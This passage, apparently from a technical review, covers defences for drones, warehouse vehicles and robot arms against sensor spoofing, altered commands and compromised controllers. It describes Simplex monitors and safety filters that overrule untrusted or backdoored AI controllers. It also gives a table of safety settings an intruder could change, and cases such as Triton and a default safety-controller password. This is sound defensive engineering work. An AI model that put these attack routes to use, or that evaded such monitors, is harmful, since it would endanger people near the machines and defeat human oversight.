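In simulation, drones with specially trained controllers have completed most of their missions despite false sensor readings or altered motor commands. The few tests on real vehicles cover only false readings. Training cannot help if the controller's commands never reach the motors.

### Why an alarm may not be enough

A warehouse cart that detects tampering can usually stop, but a drone in the air has to keep correcting its tilt many times a second, using sensors and motor commands that an attacker may be interfering with. A person may have little time to step in. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) disturbed the gyroscope of a real ground rover driving beside an obstacle, and the rover hit it five seconds later.

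Landing at once is not always safe either, because the drone may come down somewhere dangerous or within the attacker's reach. Staying in the air can also be hazardous. In one of the SpecGuard simulations, an older recovery method kept a drone from crashing after an attack on its gyroscope, but the drone sank to 15 metres on a mission that required at least 25. The same method let the drone leave its permitted area when it received a false satellite signal. A recovery controller therefore has to keep the drone within the mission's limits as well as in the air.

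### Practising against an opponent

One way to prepare a controller is adversarial training, in which it practises against an opponent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used a second learned program, the adversary, which pushed a simulated machine to make it fail. The training looks for

max over π of (min over ν of R(π, ν))

where π is the controller, ν is the adversary and R is the total reward for doing the task. The software trains the two in turn. It holds the adversary fixed while the controller improves, then holds the controller fixed while the adversary searches for new weaknesses. If the adversary never changed, the controller might learn to resist only that one pattern of pushes.

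Pinto and colleagues tested simulated walkers, a swimmer and a pendulum, but no drone. Their controllers handled pushes and changes in weight and friction better than controllers with ordinary training did. Some also did better without any disturbance. The best controller for a two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 after ordinary training.

The method can fail if the adversary becomes too strong, because a controller that always loses learns very little. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address this by having the adversary maximise a ratio:

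(total cost of the controller's errors) / (total squared size of the pushes)

Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. On the harder of two simulated pendulums, this method gave the lowest cost at every push strength. Its advantage was smaller on the easier pendulum.

### How ARMOR learns to handle false readings

ARMOR, a drone controller designed to withstand sensor spoofing and similar attacks, does not need an adversary. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, use the fact that a simulator has full details of any attack it creates, and they supply those details during training. The method has four steps:

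1. A neural network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's state and the details of the attack, including which sensor is affected, how large the error is and how long it lasts. It condenses all this into a short list of numbers.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the controller to fly using only this list.
3. A second network, the student encoder, receives the drone's last 200 recorded states but no details of the attack. It learns to produce the same list as the teacher.
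4. The finished drone carries only the student encoder and the controller.

If l̄ is the teacher's list and l is the student's, the student's training minimises

‖l − l̄‖² + ‖π(l) − π(l̄)‖² + E_type

The first term measures how much the two lists differ. The second measures how much the resulting commands differ, which is useful because a small error in the list may hardly affect one command but badly distort another. E_type penalises wrong guesses about the type of attack.

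The student needs a history of readings because a single false position can look normal, but a series of them may disagree with the measured speed. A residual test would raise an alarm over that disagreement, whereas ARMOR learns to fly despite it.

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR on one simulated quadrotor and compared it with a controller that had undergone adversarial training.

| Simulated test | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes | Adversarial training: success | Adversarial training: crashes |
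|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on five sensors, average | 88% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Slowly growing satellite-navigation error | 81% | 0% | 63% | 18% |
| Trained on false satellite signals, tested on a gyroscope attack | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Trained on gyroscope attacks, tested on false satellite signals | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

ARMOR's advantage is only five percentage points for attacks on the five sensors. It is much larger for attacks that neither controller was trained on, which matters more in practice because an attacker can try something new. Training ARMOR also took about half as many steps. ARMOR did worse when an unfamiliar attack affected two sensors at once, completing 50% to 55% of missions and crashing in 8% to 10%.

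A mission counted as a success if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal. A delivery drone that close to its goal could still be in a neighbour's garden, so the success rate does not measure the danger to people on the ground.

### Tests on real vehicles

SpecGuard, a learned controller that takes over when a detector reports a sensor attack, provides some evidence from outside simulation. In training, it is rewarded for how well it keeps the vehicle within limits such as minimum height and distance from obstacles. In simulation, it recovered from 92% of sudden attacks without any collisions, compared with 38% to 46% for five earlier methods.

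Dash and colleagues then ran 20 missions with a real drone and 20 with a real rover, attacking one sensor at a time. The drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of them. Neither crashed, but 20 flights are too few to show that crashes would be rare. A drone that crashed in 14% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 flights without a crash. SpecGuard also depends on its detector, which a slow enough drift might not trigger.

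Other researchers use similar training to help drones handle wind and other ordinary disturbances. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that is given the exact outside forces during training. Small drones have no sensors to measure these forces in flight, so the controller then uses a learned estimate instead. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) reports flights of real Crazyflie drones in changing wind, close to a surface, and with a hanging weight equal to 20% of the drone's mass. Its adaptive controller reduced position errors by up to 34% compared with other methods. Such flights show that learned adaptation can work on real hardware, but an attacker, unlike wind, would look for the controller's weak points.

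### When the attacker changes the command

ARMOR's training deals with false readings. An action-space attack alters the controller's commands instead, and checks on the inputs miss it because the readings can all be true. The controller writes each command into the computer's memory, and other software reads it a moment later to drive the motors. An intruder who can change that part of the memory can alter the command before the other software reads it.

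Ordinary feedback can correct some of the damage. Suppose the controller commands a speed of K(g − s), where g is the goal and s is the drone's true position, and the attacker adds a constant b. The drone stops where

K(g − s) + b = 0, so s = g + b/K

With K = 0.5 per second and b = 0.2 metres per second, the drone stops 0.4 metres past its goal. A controller that also responds to accumulated error would slowly remove this offset, but would work poorly if the attacker kept changing b. Altered tilt commands are more urgent, because a drone that tips too far can fall before the feedback corrects it.

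Researchers have trained controllers on altered commands. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions of the problem. In one, an adversary's command sometimes replaces the controller's, and in the other, the adversary adds a change to the controller's command. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) tested such training on a simulated lunar lander in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*. Altered commands cut an ordinary controller's average score from 2.21 to 0.74, where a score below 1 meant the lander had crashed or flown out of view. A controller trained under the same attack still scored 2.39.

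Later results on harder tasks show only partial protection. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, trained controllers against an estimate of the worst possible change to each command. On a simulated four-legged walker, the strongest attack cut an ordinary controller's score from 5,548 to 719 and the specially trained one's from 6,228 to 2,853. An older method that trained a separate adversary scored only 705 on this task without any attack. All these controllers send their commands to the motors with no later check, so nothing corrects a command that an attacker has changed.

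### How ASGARD corrects commands

ASGARD, which Salehi and Pattabiraman presented in September 2026, adds a small neural network called the monitor between the controller and the motors. It reuses ARMOR's teacher and student, but the teacher now receives details of altered commands instead of false readings. On the drone, the software repeats three steps:

1. The student encoder condenses the recent states and commands into a short list of numbers, l_t.
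2. The controller uses l_t to compute a command, a_t. The software also predicts the state ŝ_{t+1} that the drone should reach next.
3. The monitor receives l_t, the prediction, and the command as it arrives, a′_t, which an attacker may have changed. It outputs a corrected command, ã_t.

In short,

ã_t = M(l_t, a′_t, ŝ_{t+1})

where M is the monitor. During training, the teacher's monitor learns to make ã_t match the original command a_t, using a mixture of normal and attacked steps. The drone's monitor then learns to give the same corrections without the details of the attack. It should pass normal commands through unchanged and repair altered ones. Because it produces a command at every step, it does not have to decide whether an attack is under way.

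Salehi and Pattabiraman compared ASGARD with ARMOR, which they retrained on altered commands, and with a learned controller with no encoder or monitor. All the tests used one simulated quadrotor.

| Altered command | Plain: success | Plain: crashes | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes | ASGARD: success | ASGARD: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (forward movement) | 18% | 69% | 25% | 57% | 95% | 0% |
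| Roll (sideways movement) | 19% | 80% | 23% | 75% | 94% | 0% |
| Thrust (height) | 61% | 3% | 68% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64% | 35% | 85% | 14% | 94% | 0% |
| All four at once | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% | 10% |

When an attack altered one command, ASGARD completed 95% of missions on average, compared with about 50% for ARMOR and 40% for the plain controller. Results varied widely between commands. ASGARD helped most against changes to pitch and roll, which tilt the drone. ARMOR already completed 85% of missions when only the gain changed.

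With all four commands altered, ASGARD completed 67% of missions and crashed in 10%. The other 23% ended in neither success nor a crash, presumably because time ran out. The test could have been harder, because the changes to pitch, thrust and gain were smaller than when the researchers altered each one alone.

The researchers also trained ASGARD on changes to one command and tested it on the other three. After training on pitch alone, ASGARD completed 77% of missions on average and crashed in 8%, compared with 49% and 35% for ARMOR. After training on gain alone, it completed 74% and crashed in 9%, compared with 31% and 57% for ARMOR. The paper describes ASGARD's success rate as roughly two to three times ARMOR's, but these averages are 1.6 and 2.4 times as high. ASGARD's lowest success rate was 44%, on pitch changes after training on gain.

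ASGARD and ARMOR differed most when the roll command was changed gradually, with ASGARD completing every mission and ARMOR crashing in every one. In these simulations, a crash means that the drone left the permitted flight space or tilted beyond a safe angle. The drones' average distance from their destination was almost the same, at 0.39 metres for ASGARD and 0.42 metres for ARMOR, so an operator who watched only this distance would have had little warning of the crashes.

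### What the ASGARD tests leave open

ARMOR is a weak baseline because it was built for false sensor readings and cannot correct a command after computing it. Salehi and Pattabiraman did not test controllers trained specifically against altered commands, such as the one by Nie and colleagues. They also did not test a simpler version of their own design, in which a second copy of the controller replaces the monitor. The controller computes its command from l_t, which the monitor also receives, so the copy could recompute the original command exactly if the controller always gives the same command for the same input. Comparing the two designs would show how much the learned correction adds.

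The results also assume that the attacker cannot alter the encoder, the controller or the monitor, which the researchers place in read-only memory. Read-only memory protects the stored programs, but the drone recalculates l_t, the prediction and the corrected command at every step. These values need writable memory, so an intruder with full control of the computer might change them. Running the monitor on a separate processor close to the motors would make the assumption more realistic.

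The monitor cannot undo a change made after its own output. Mahmood, Ali and Akhtar (2026), in *Path Invariance of a Quadrotor System under Cyber Attacks with Theoretical Guarantees*, study such a case, in which an attacker fully controls one of the four rotors. Their controller uses equations instead of learning. It measures what the hijacked rotor is doing and adjusts the other three to keep the drone on its path, giving up control of part of the drone's rotation. They demonstrate this in simulation and prove that it works, but the proof requires the drone to detect the attack, measure the hijacked rotor's effect at every moment and keep the other three rotors secure.

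ASGARD's tests did not include false sensor readings either. Its encoder relies on the drone's recorded states, so an attacker who falsified the readings while altering the commands could cause the monitor to misidentify the correct command.

### When commands do not arrive

An attacker can also destabilise a drone by blocking its commands. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues studied this in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (September 2026), using a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. When a new command failed to arrive, the motors kept following the last one, which became less suitable as the drone's position and tilt changed. A drone rotating at 60 degrees a second, for example, would tilt another 45 degrees in 0.75 seconds if nothing slowed the rotation.

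The researchers tested four controllers, and the attack eventually crashed the drone with all of them. The average blocked time before a crash was about 0.65 and 0.76 seconds for two controllers, and between 1.1 and 1.2 seconds for the other two. Three of the four had runtime assurance with a backup controller, but the attack blocked the backup's commands too.

The danger depends on where the drone's commands are computed. Most drones stabilise themselves with an onboard computer, so jamming the radio does not interrupt the commands to the motors. A drone that receives its steering commands by radio from a workstation, as some experimental ones do, is more exposed. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the stabilising controller on board and connecting it directly to the motors. Haroon and colleagues also derive a minimum time that commands must be blocked before the drone crashes. Engineers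 can calculate this time from a simplified model of the drone and use it as a first estimate of how quickly an onboard backup has to respond.

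## How can a separate safety system overrule a compromised controller?

A separate safety system can overrule a compromised controller if every command has to pass through it, or if it can cut power to the motors. It can do this without detecting the attack, as long as it recognises that the machine is getting too close to a person or a limit and acts while there is still room to recover. The protection fails if the attacker can also falsify the safety system's sensor readings or change its settings.

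### The Simplex design

Developers cannot test a learned controller in every situation it will meet. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, therefore recommends runtime assurance in addition to testing and mathematical proof. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new control software safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

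*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple test checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. A movement command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the correct one. The Simplex monitor therefore checks where the command would take the machine, and rejects it if it could lead to instability.

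Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its second controller uses the much simpler control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the second can handle.

A backup works best if it differs from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated components can share design faults, which are common in learned software. A second copy of a backdoored model, for example, would respond to the same trigger.

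### The recoverable region

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the machine leaves the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the machine within its limits. A machine can leave this region before it breaks any limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet (0.6 metres) from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

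For a cart driving towards a wall, the edge of the region is the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.73 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and finds the cart 1.8 metres from the wall. The monitor has to brake the cart at once, because by the next check it would be 1.6 metres away, too close to stop in time.

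The same formula gives a rough minimum height for a drone. A drone sinking at 10 metres a second that reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows at 5 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. The full region also depends on tilt, wind and battery charge, so engineers often can't calculate it in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the software repeatedly predicts what a fixed backup manoeuvre would do from the current state and checks that it would end safely.

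A system of this kind saved a pilot's life in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a human, and the backup worked without any information about why the commands were wrong.

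Aircraft makers have an industry standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269. Small drones usually have simpler protection, such as a geofence, which makes the autopilot turn back or land when the drone reaches a set boundary. PX4's developers recommend a spring-loaded switch for RAPTOR, their neural-network controller. This also follows the Simplex pattern, except that a person does the monitoring.

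Developers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof holds for any command the controller might send. But the proof holds only if the model of the machine is accurate. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the recoverable region is smaller than the monitor calculates, and the monitor switches too late.

### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor either accepts the AI's commands or takes over completely. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as possible. Engineers define a safety measure h(x), which is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then chooses the command u that will

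minimise ‖u − u_AI‖ while keeping ḣ ≥ −αh

where u_AI is the AI's command, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when there is plenty of room, but only slowly near the limit. At the limit h is zero, so it may not fall at all.

Take a cart that has to stay at least 1 metre from a wall. If x is its distance from the wall, then h = x − 1. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h by v every second, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

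| Distance from the wall | Safety measure h | Highest speed towards the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

At a distance of 3 metres, the filter reduces an AI command of 2 metres a second to 1 but leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged. The cart must also be able to slow down as fast as the limit falls. Starting from 2 metres a second, this requires braking of 1 m/s² if α = 0.5, which this cart can manage, but 2 m/s² if α = 1, which is more than its brakes can provide.

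ASGARD, the drone defence, tries to restore the controller's original command. A safety filter lets an altered command through if it is safe, so an attacker could still send the cart to the wrong shelf. But the filter also stops dangerous commands that come from a backdoor, where there is no correct original to restore. Like ASGARD's monitor, the filter has to be the last step before the motors.

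Engineers have begun to try these filters on full-sized aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one on the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet converted for research.

### When the filter receives false data

A safety filter computes h from the estimated state, so a false estimate can make a dangerous command look safe. Suppose an attacker makes the cart in the example appear 3 metres further from the wall than it is. When the cart reaches the wall, the filter still computes a distance of 3 metres and allows a speed of 1 metre a second, so the cart crashes even though the filter's arithmetic is correct.

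One remedy is to allow only commands that would be safe in every state consistent with the readings. If one sensor puts the wall 5 metres away and another puts it at 2 metres, and either might be false, the filter has to limit the cart to 0.5 metres a second, which is safe at the shorter distance. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies this rule to machines that linear equations can describe. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate every possible state when an attacker who knows everything about the system has falsified too many sensors for the software to identify the true state. Their work is mathematical and uses a vehicle moving in two dimensions as its example.

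*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the method to drones. In tests, including flights of a real drone, the filter kept the drone out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack. The filter would fail if a fake satellite signal misled both units in the same way, because the drone's true position would no longer be among the states it considers.

An attacker who can't cause a crash can still exploit this caution to slow a cart to a crawl, by making one sensor falsely detect a nearby wall. For a drone, the possible states may require opposite actions. If one reading puts the drone below its minimum height and the other above its maximum, no command can correct both.

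### Protective fields on warehouse vehicles

Warehouse vehicles reduce the problem of false data by using a separate sensor for safety. A safety-rated laser scanner near the floor measures the distance to surrounding objects, and a safety controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes if anything is inside the protective field. The safety controller does not need a map, object recognition or input from the navigation computer. If a backdoored model steers the vehicle towards a worker, the scanner will still detect the worker's legs.

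The protective field has to be longer than the stopping distance, which changes with speed and braking:

| Speed | Braking | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.40 m | 1.33 m | 1.73 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.75 m/s² | 0.40 m | 2.67 m | 3.07 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.75 m/s² | 0.20 m | 0.67 m | 0.87 m |

Suppose an engineer sets the field to 1.8 metres, just enough for a vehicle with good brakes to stop from 2 metres a second. If a wet floor or worn brakes halve the deceleration, the vehicle will hit a person standing at the edge of the field at about 1.4 metres a second. With an enforced limit of 1 metre a second, it would stop in 0.87 metres even with the weak braking, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

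The formula also assumes the person stands still. Someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres a second from 1.73 metres away would meet it after half a second, while it was still moving at about 1.5 metres a second. Real fields therefore need extra length to allow for people's movement, and for scanner measurement errors. Many vehicles also have a larger warning field, which slows them before anyone reaches the protective field.

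A vehicle that always used its longest field would keep stopping for shelves in narrow aisles, so the safety controller uses long fields at high speed and short ones at low speed. This switching is an obvious target for an attacker. A field of 0.6 metres gives a vehicle with good brakes enough room to stop from 1 metre a second. If an attacker selected that field while the vehicle was travelling at 2 metres a second, the vehicle would have almost no time to brake and would hit a person at more than 1.8 metres a second.

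### Settings the navigation computer must not change

An intruder may control everything on the navigation computer, so the safety controller should treat that computer as hostile. Sha makes this a condition of the whole design: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part. For a warehouse vehicle, the condition applies to several settings:

| Setting | What an intruder could do by changing it |
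|---|---|
| Size and shape of the protective fields | Shrink a field until the vehicle can't stop in time |
| Rules for choosing a field | Use a short field at high speed |
| Speed limit that the safety controller enforces | Make the stopping distance longer than any field |
| Speed and steering readings used for these decisions | Hide that the vehicle is going too fast |
| Places where the scanner may ignore objects, such as a loading station | Turn off detection in an aisle where people work |
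| Conditions for restarting after a stop | Drive off while someone is still trapped |
| The safety controller's program and password | Change everything above |

The safety controller needs its own speed sensors on the wheels, connected by their own wires. If it relies on the navigation computer for the speed, an intruder who controls that computer can report 1 metre a second while driving the robot at 2.

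The navigation computer can safely request a lower speed or a longer field, because the worst result is an unnecessary stop. Engineers can therefore have the safety controller accept only requests that make the vehicle more cautious. Sha also suggests placing the trusted part in the circuits of a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

### Dangers that a scanner does not detect

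A scanner near the floor covers only a thin horizontal slice. It detects an ankle but may miss a person leaning into the aisle from a platform, or a shelf that sticks out at head height. It may also fail to cover the space around a load wider than the vehicle. If a load sticks out half a metre in front of a vehicle with a protective field of 1.8 metres, the load is 1.3 metres from a person when the brakes get their signal. It will hit the person at about 1.1 metres a second even if the brakes work perfectly.

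The international safety standard for these vehicles, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), partly addresses this problem by defining a vehicle's path as the whole area swept by the vehicle and its load, and its speed as that of the fastest-moving point on either. But the safety controller can use these definitions only if it has the right dimensions. If the fleet controller supplies the load's size, a false message could lead the safety controller to treat a wide load as narrow.

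Speed and force limits on picking arms have a similar weakness. They protect people from bruises and crushing, but injury also depends on what touches the skin. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object, produces 0.1 newtons per square millimetre through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres. The same push produces 1,000 times the pressure through a blade with a contact area of 1 square millimetre. The planner in the MuTRAP experiment directed an arm to cut a model hand, and injuring a real one would not have required unusual speed or force. A safety controller would need to identify the tool and apply stricter limits when the arm holds a sharp one.

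A cart can also obey every limit on movement and stay away from people while doing something unsafe, such as leaving a pallet in front of a fire exit or carrying a leaking chemical container into a break room. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most runtime filters deal with collisions and nearby manoeuvres. It proposes checking whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle complete its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A warehouse could use a similar check to keep carts away from exits. Such a check is harder to isolate than a scanner because it needs a trustworthy map and list of loads.

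### Triton and later attacks on safety controllers

Attackers can also target the safety controller itself. In 2017 intruders used malware called Triton to attack a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers to shut down equipment when conditions became dangerous. These controllers were separate from the ordinary control system, but the intruders reached an engineering workstation that could reprogram them. Each controller had a physical key switch to block new programs, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed reprogramming.

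The attack was discovered in August 2017, when some of the controllers detected a fault in their own programs and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt. FireEye, the security company that investigated, judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. If they had succeeded, the plant could have kept running normally with its protection disabled, and staff might have noticed only when a dangerous fault occurred.

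The plant kept its safety controllers separate from the ordinary control system, as engineers do to protect against random faults, so a failure in that system would not have broken them. But the attack reached them through a network connection used to load new programs. In a warehouse, the corresponding weak point is the laptop or web page that technicians use to adjust the protective fields. Operators can disconnect it after each use, and a key or switch on the vehicle can block changes between adjustments, provided staff return it to the locked position.

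In 2020, researchers found a comparable weakness in warehouse vehicles from Mobile Industrial Robots. Besides the open Wi-Fi and default dashboard passwords, the vehicles had a default password on the safety controller, listed as CVE-2020-10276. An intruder with that password could load a changed program and disable the automatic stop for nearby objects. The vehicle would still navigate, so staff would have little reason to suspect a problem before an accident. The researchers were disclosing a flaw, not describing an attack on a working warehouse.

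Attackers have also remained interested in industrial safety equipment. In 2019 FireEye reported that the group behind Triton had broken into a second industrial site. In April 2022 US agencies warned about a set of attack tools, known as Pipedream or Incontroller, whose targets included an Omron safety controller. Investigators found the tools before any known use.

### What the standards require

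ISO 3691-4, the standard on driverless industrial trucks, covers both automated guided vehicles (AGVs) and autonomous mobile robots (AMRs). Its second edition dates from June 2023. It sets requirements for braking, detection of excessive speed, detection of people in the vehicle's path, and the parts of the control system that perform these functions. It also sets rules for preparing the building, including clearances and areas closed to people. It does not cover vehicles in places open to the public, vehicles that a person drives remotely, or dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

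Engineers give each safety function a performance level, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. The required level depends on the hazard, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021). Detecting people generally requires level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure covers only random faults, not tampering. None of the standards that ISO 3691-4 incorporates is devoted to cybersecurity, but one of them, ISO 13849-1, requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings.

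Picking arms fall under ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers the finished installation, including its tools and fences. An arm fitted with a knife needs an assessment of the whole installation, because the arm alone may be harmless. The 2025 edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly, includes earlier guidance on people and robots working together, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

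These standards are voluntary in themselves, though manufacturers often use them to show that they comply with the law.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require machines to be protected against tampering. Manufacturers must use the older Machinery Directive until then and cannot choose between the two, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

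| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the AI rules for machines out of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for adding the AI rules to the Machinery Regulation |

The Machinery Regulation has two main provisions on attacks. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a dangerous situation, and the machine must record evidence of any change to its software or configuration. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it, so a manufacturer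 would find it hard to justify a default password printed in a manual.

Other provisions match the engineering rules for warehouse vehicles closely:

- Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function, even while the machine is learning, if the change could be dangerous.
- An autonomous vehicle must work in an enclosed area, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk.
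- The vehicle must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.
- A remote supervisor may only stop the vehicle, start it, or move it to a safe place.

The regulation also requires records that could help investigators tell an attack from an accident. Machines must keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Self-learning machines must also keep data on their safety software's decisions for one year. Manufacturers only have to provide these records when an authority gives a reason for requesting them, so an injured warehouse worker could not simply ask to see them.

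Engineers still have no agreed way to meet the tampering rules. The European standard meant to explain protection against corruption, prEN 50742, is still in development, according to the testing company Nemko.

The rules for AI that performs a safety function are more disputed. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that stops changing after the manufacturer trains it.

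The AI Act would have added detailed duties on training data, cybersecurity and quality management. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the Digital Omnibus removed these duties from machines before any replacement was ready. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks, notes that the general safety requirements still apply and that manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, so the ban on dangerous tampering doesn't depend on the delayed rules. The delayed rules do include the duties on training data, which bear most directly on backdoors.

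The regulation will leave many machines unchanged, because dealers may keep selling those that were lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027, and warehouses will use them for years. It mostly does not cover drones, since it excludes air transport and leaves aviation products to EU aviation law where that law covers the same hazards.

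## What should a robot, a drone or a fleet do once something is wrong?

A warehouse cart should usually brake and stay where it is, but a drone has to keep flying until it can land, and a robot arm may have to keep gripping its load. Engineers call a system fail-safe if, after a fault, it goes to a harmless state, and fail-operational if it keeps working safely. Choosing a safe response is harder during an attack, because a drone that flies home relies on a navigation signal that may be false, and an attacker can misuse a remote stop to shut down a whole site.

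### Carts and arms

A cart on a level floor can usually become harmless by cutting its drive power and applying its brakes, which requires no map, camera or network. But a stopped cart is still a hazard if it blocks a fire exit or has pinned someone against a rack.

Stopping a robot arm is less simple, because the stop itself can cause harm. If the gripper opens when the power fails, the load drops, and a 10 kg box that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 150 joules of energy. If the brakes lock while the arm is pressing someone against a conveyor, the person stays trapped. Designers can fit a gripper that springs closed without power and brakes that staff can release by hand.

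EU law will require some of this from January 2027. Under the consolidated Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026), a machine must not drop or throw what it is holding when its power or network connection fails. Its stop controls must also stop connected equipment that could be dangerous, such as a conveyor that keeps pushing boxes towards a stopped arm.

### A drone's options

*Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a page in the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, ranks a drone's possible responses by severity, from a warning to turning off all the controllers. Each response depends on something an attack might take away.

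| Response | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A position estimate, working motors and battery charge | A false position makes the drone drift |
| Return home | A global position, a recorded home position and enough charge for the trip | A false position leads it to the wrong place |
| Land | A position relative to a local starting point, and clear ground below | It comes down on a road or a crowd |
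| Descend without a position | Working motors and control of tilt | Wind carries it sideways |
| Cut the motors | A command that reaches the motors | It falls |
| Release a parachute | A working parachute and trigger, and enough height | It drifts, or hits the ground before the parachute opens |

If a quadrotor on an automatic flight loses its position estimate, PX4 tries to return home, then to land, and finally to descend without a position. This sequence suits a lost positioning signal, but a convincing counterfeit signal may leave the software with a false position that it still treats as valid, so the failsafe never starts. If the radio link then fails and the drone is set to return home, it will miss home by the size of the position error. Engineers therefore need to test a lost link and a false position together as well as separately.

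PX4 can also compare the positions from two satellite receivers and respond if they differ by more than a set distance. By default it only warns the operator. A drone set to return home in response still has to rely on one of the receivers, so landing is often the better choice if the ground below is clear.

For most failures, PX4 first makes the drone hover for a set time so that a person can step in. The person has to switch flight modes, because moving the control sticks has no effect during this pause. If several failures occur at once, PX4 uses the most severe of their responses. Landing counts as more severe than returning home, regardless of what is below, so a drone over a motorway could land there even if it could fly home.

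PX4's ordinary geofence has a similar limit, because it acts only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds an inner boundary with a milder response, such as hovering. The gap between the two boundaries has to exceed the drone's stopping distance, v²/(2a), with an allowance for wind and position error. At 12 metres a second with braking of 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 24 metres. PX4 names the two boundaries after zones in SORA, a framework that many countries use to approve complex drone flights. A drone that leaves the outer zone typically has to end its flight at once. Both boundaries fail if the drone's estimated position is wrong.

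### Cutting the motors and parachutes

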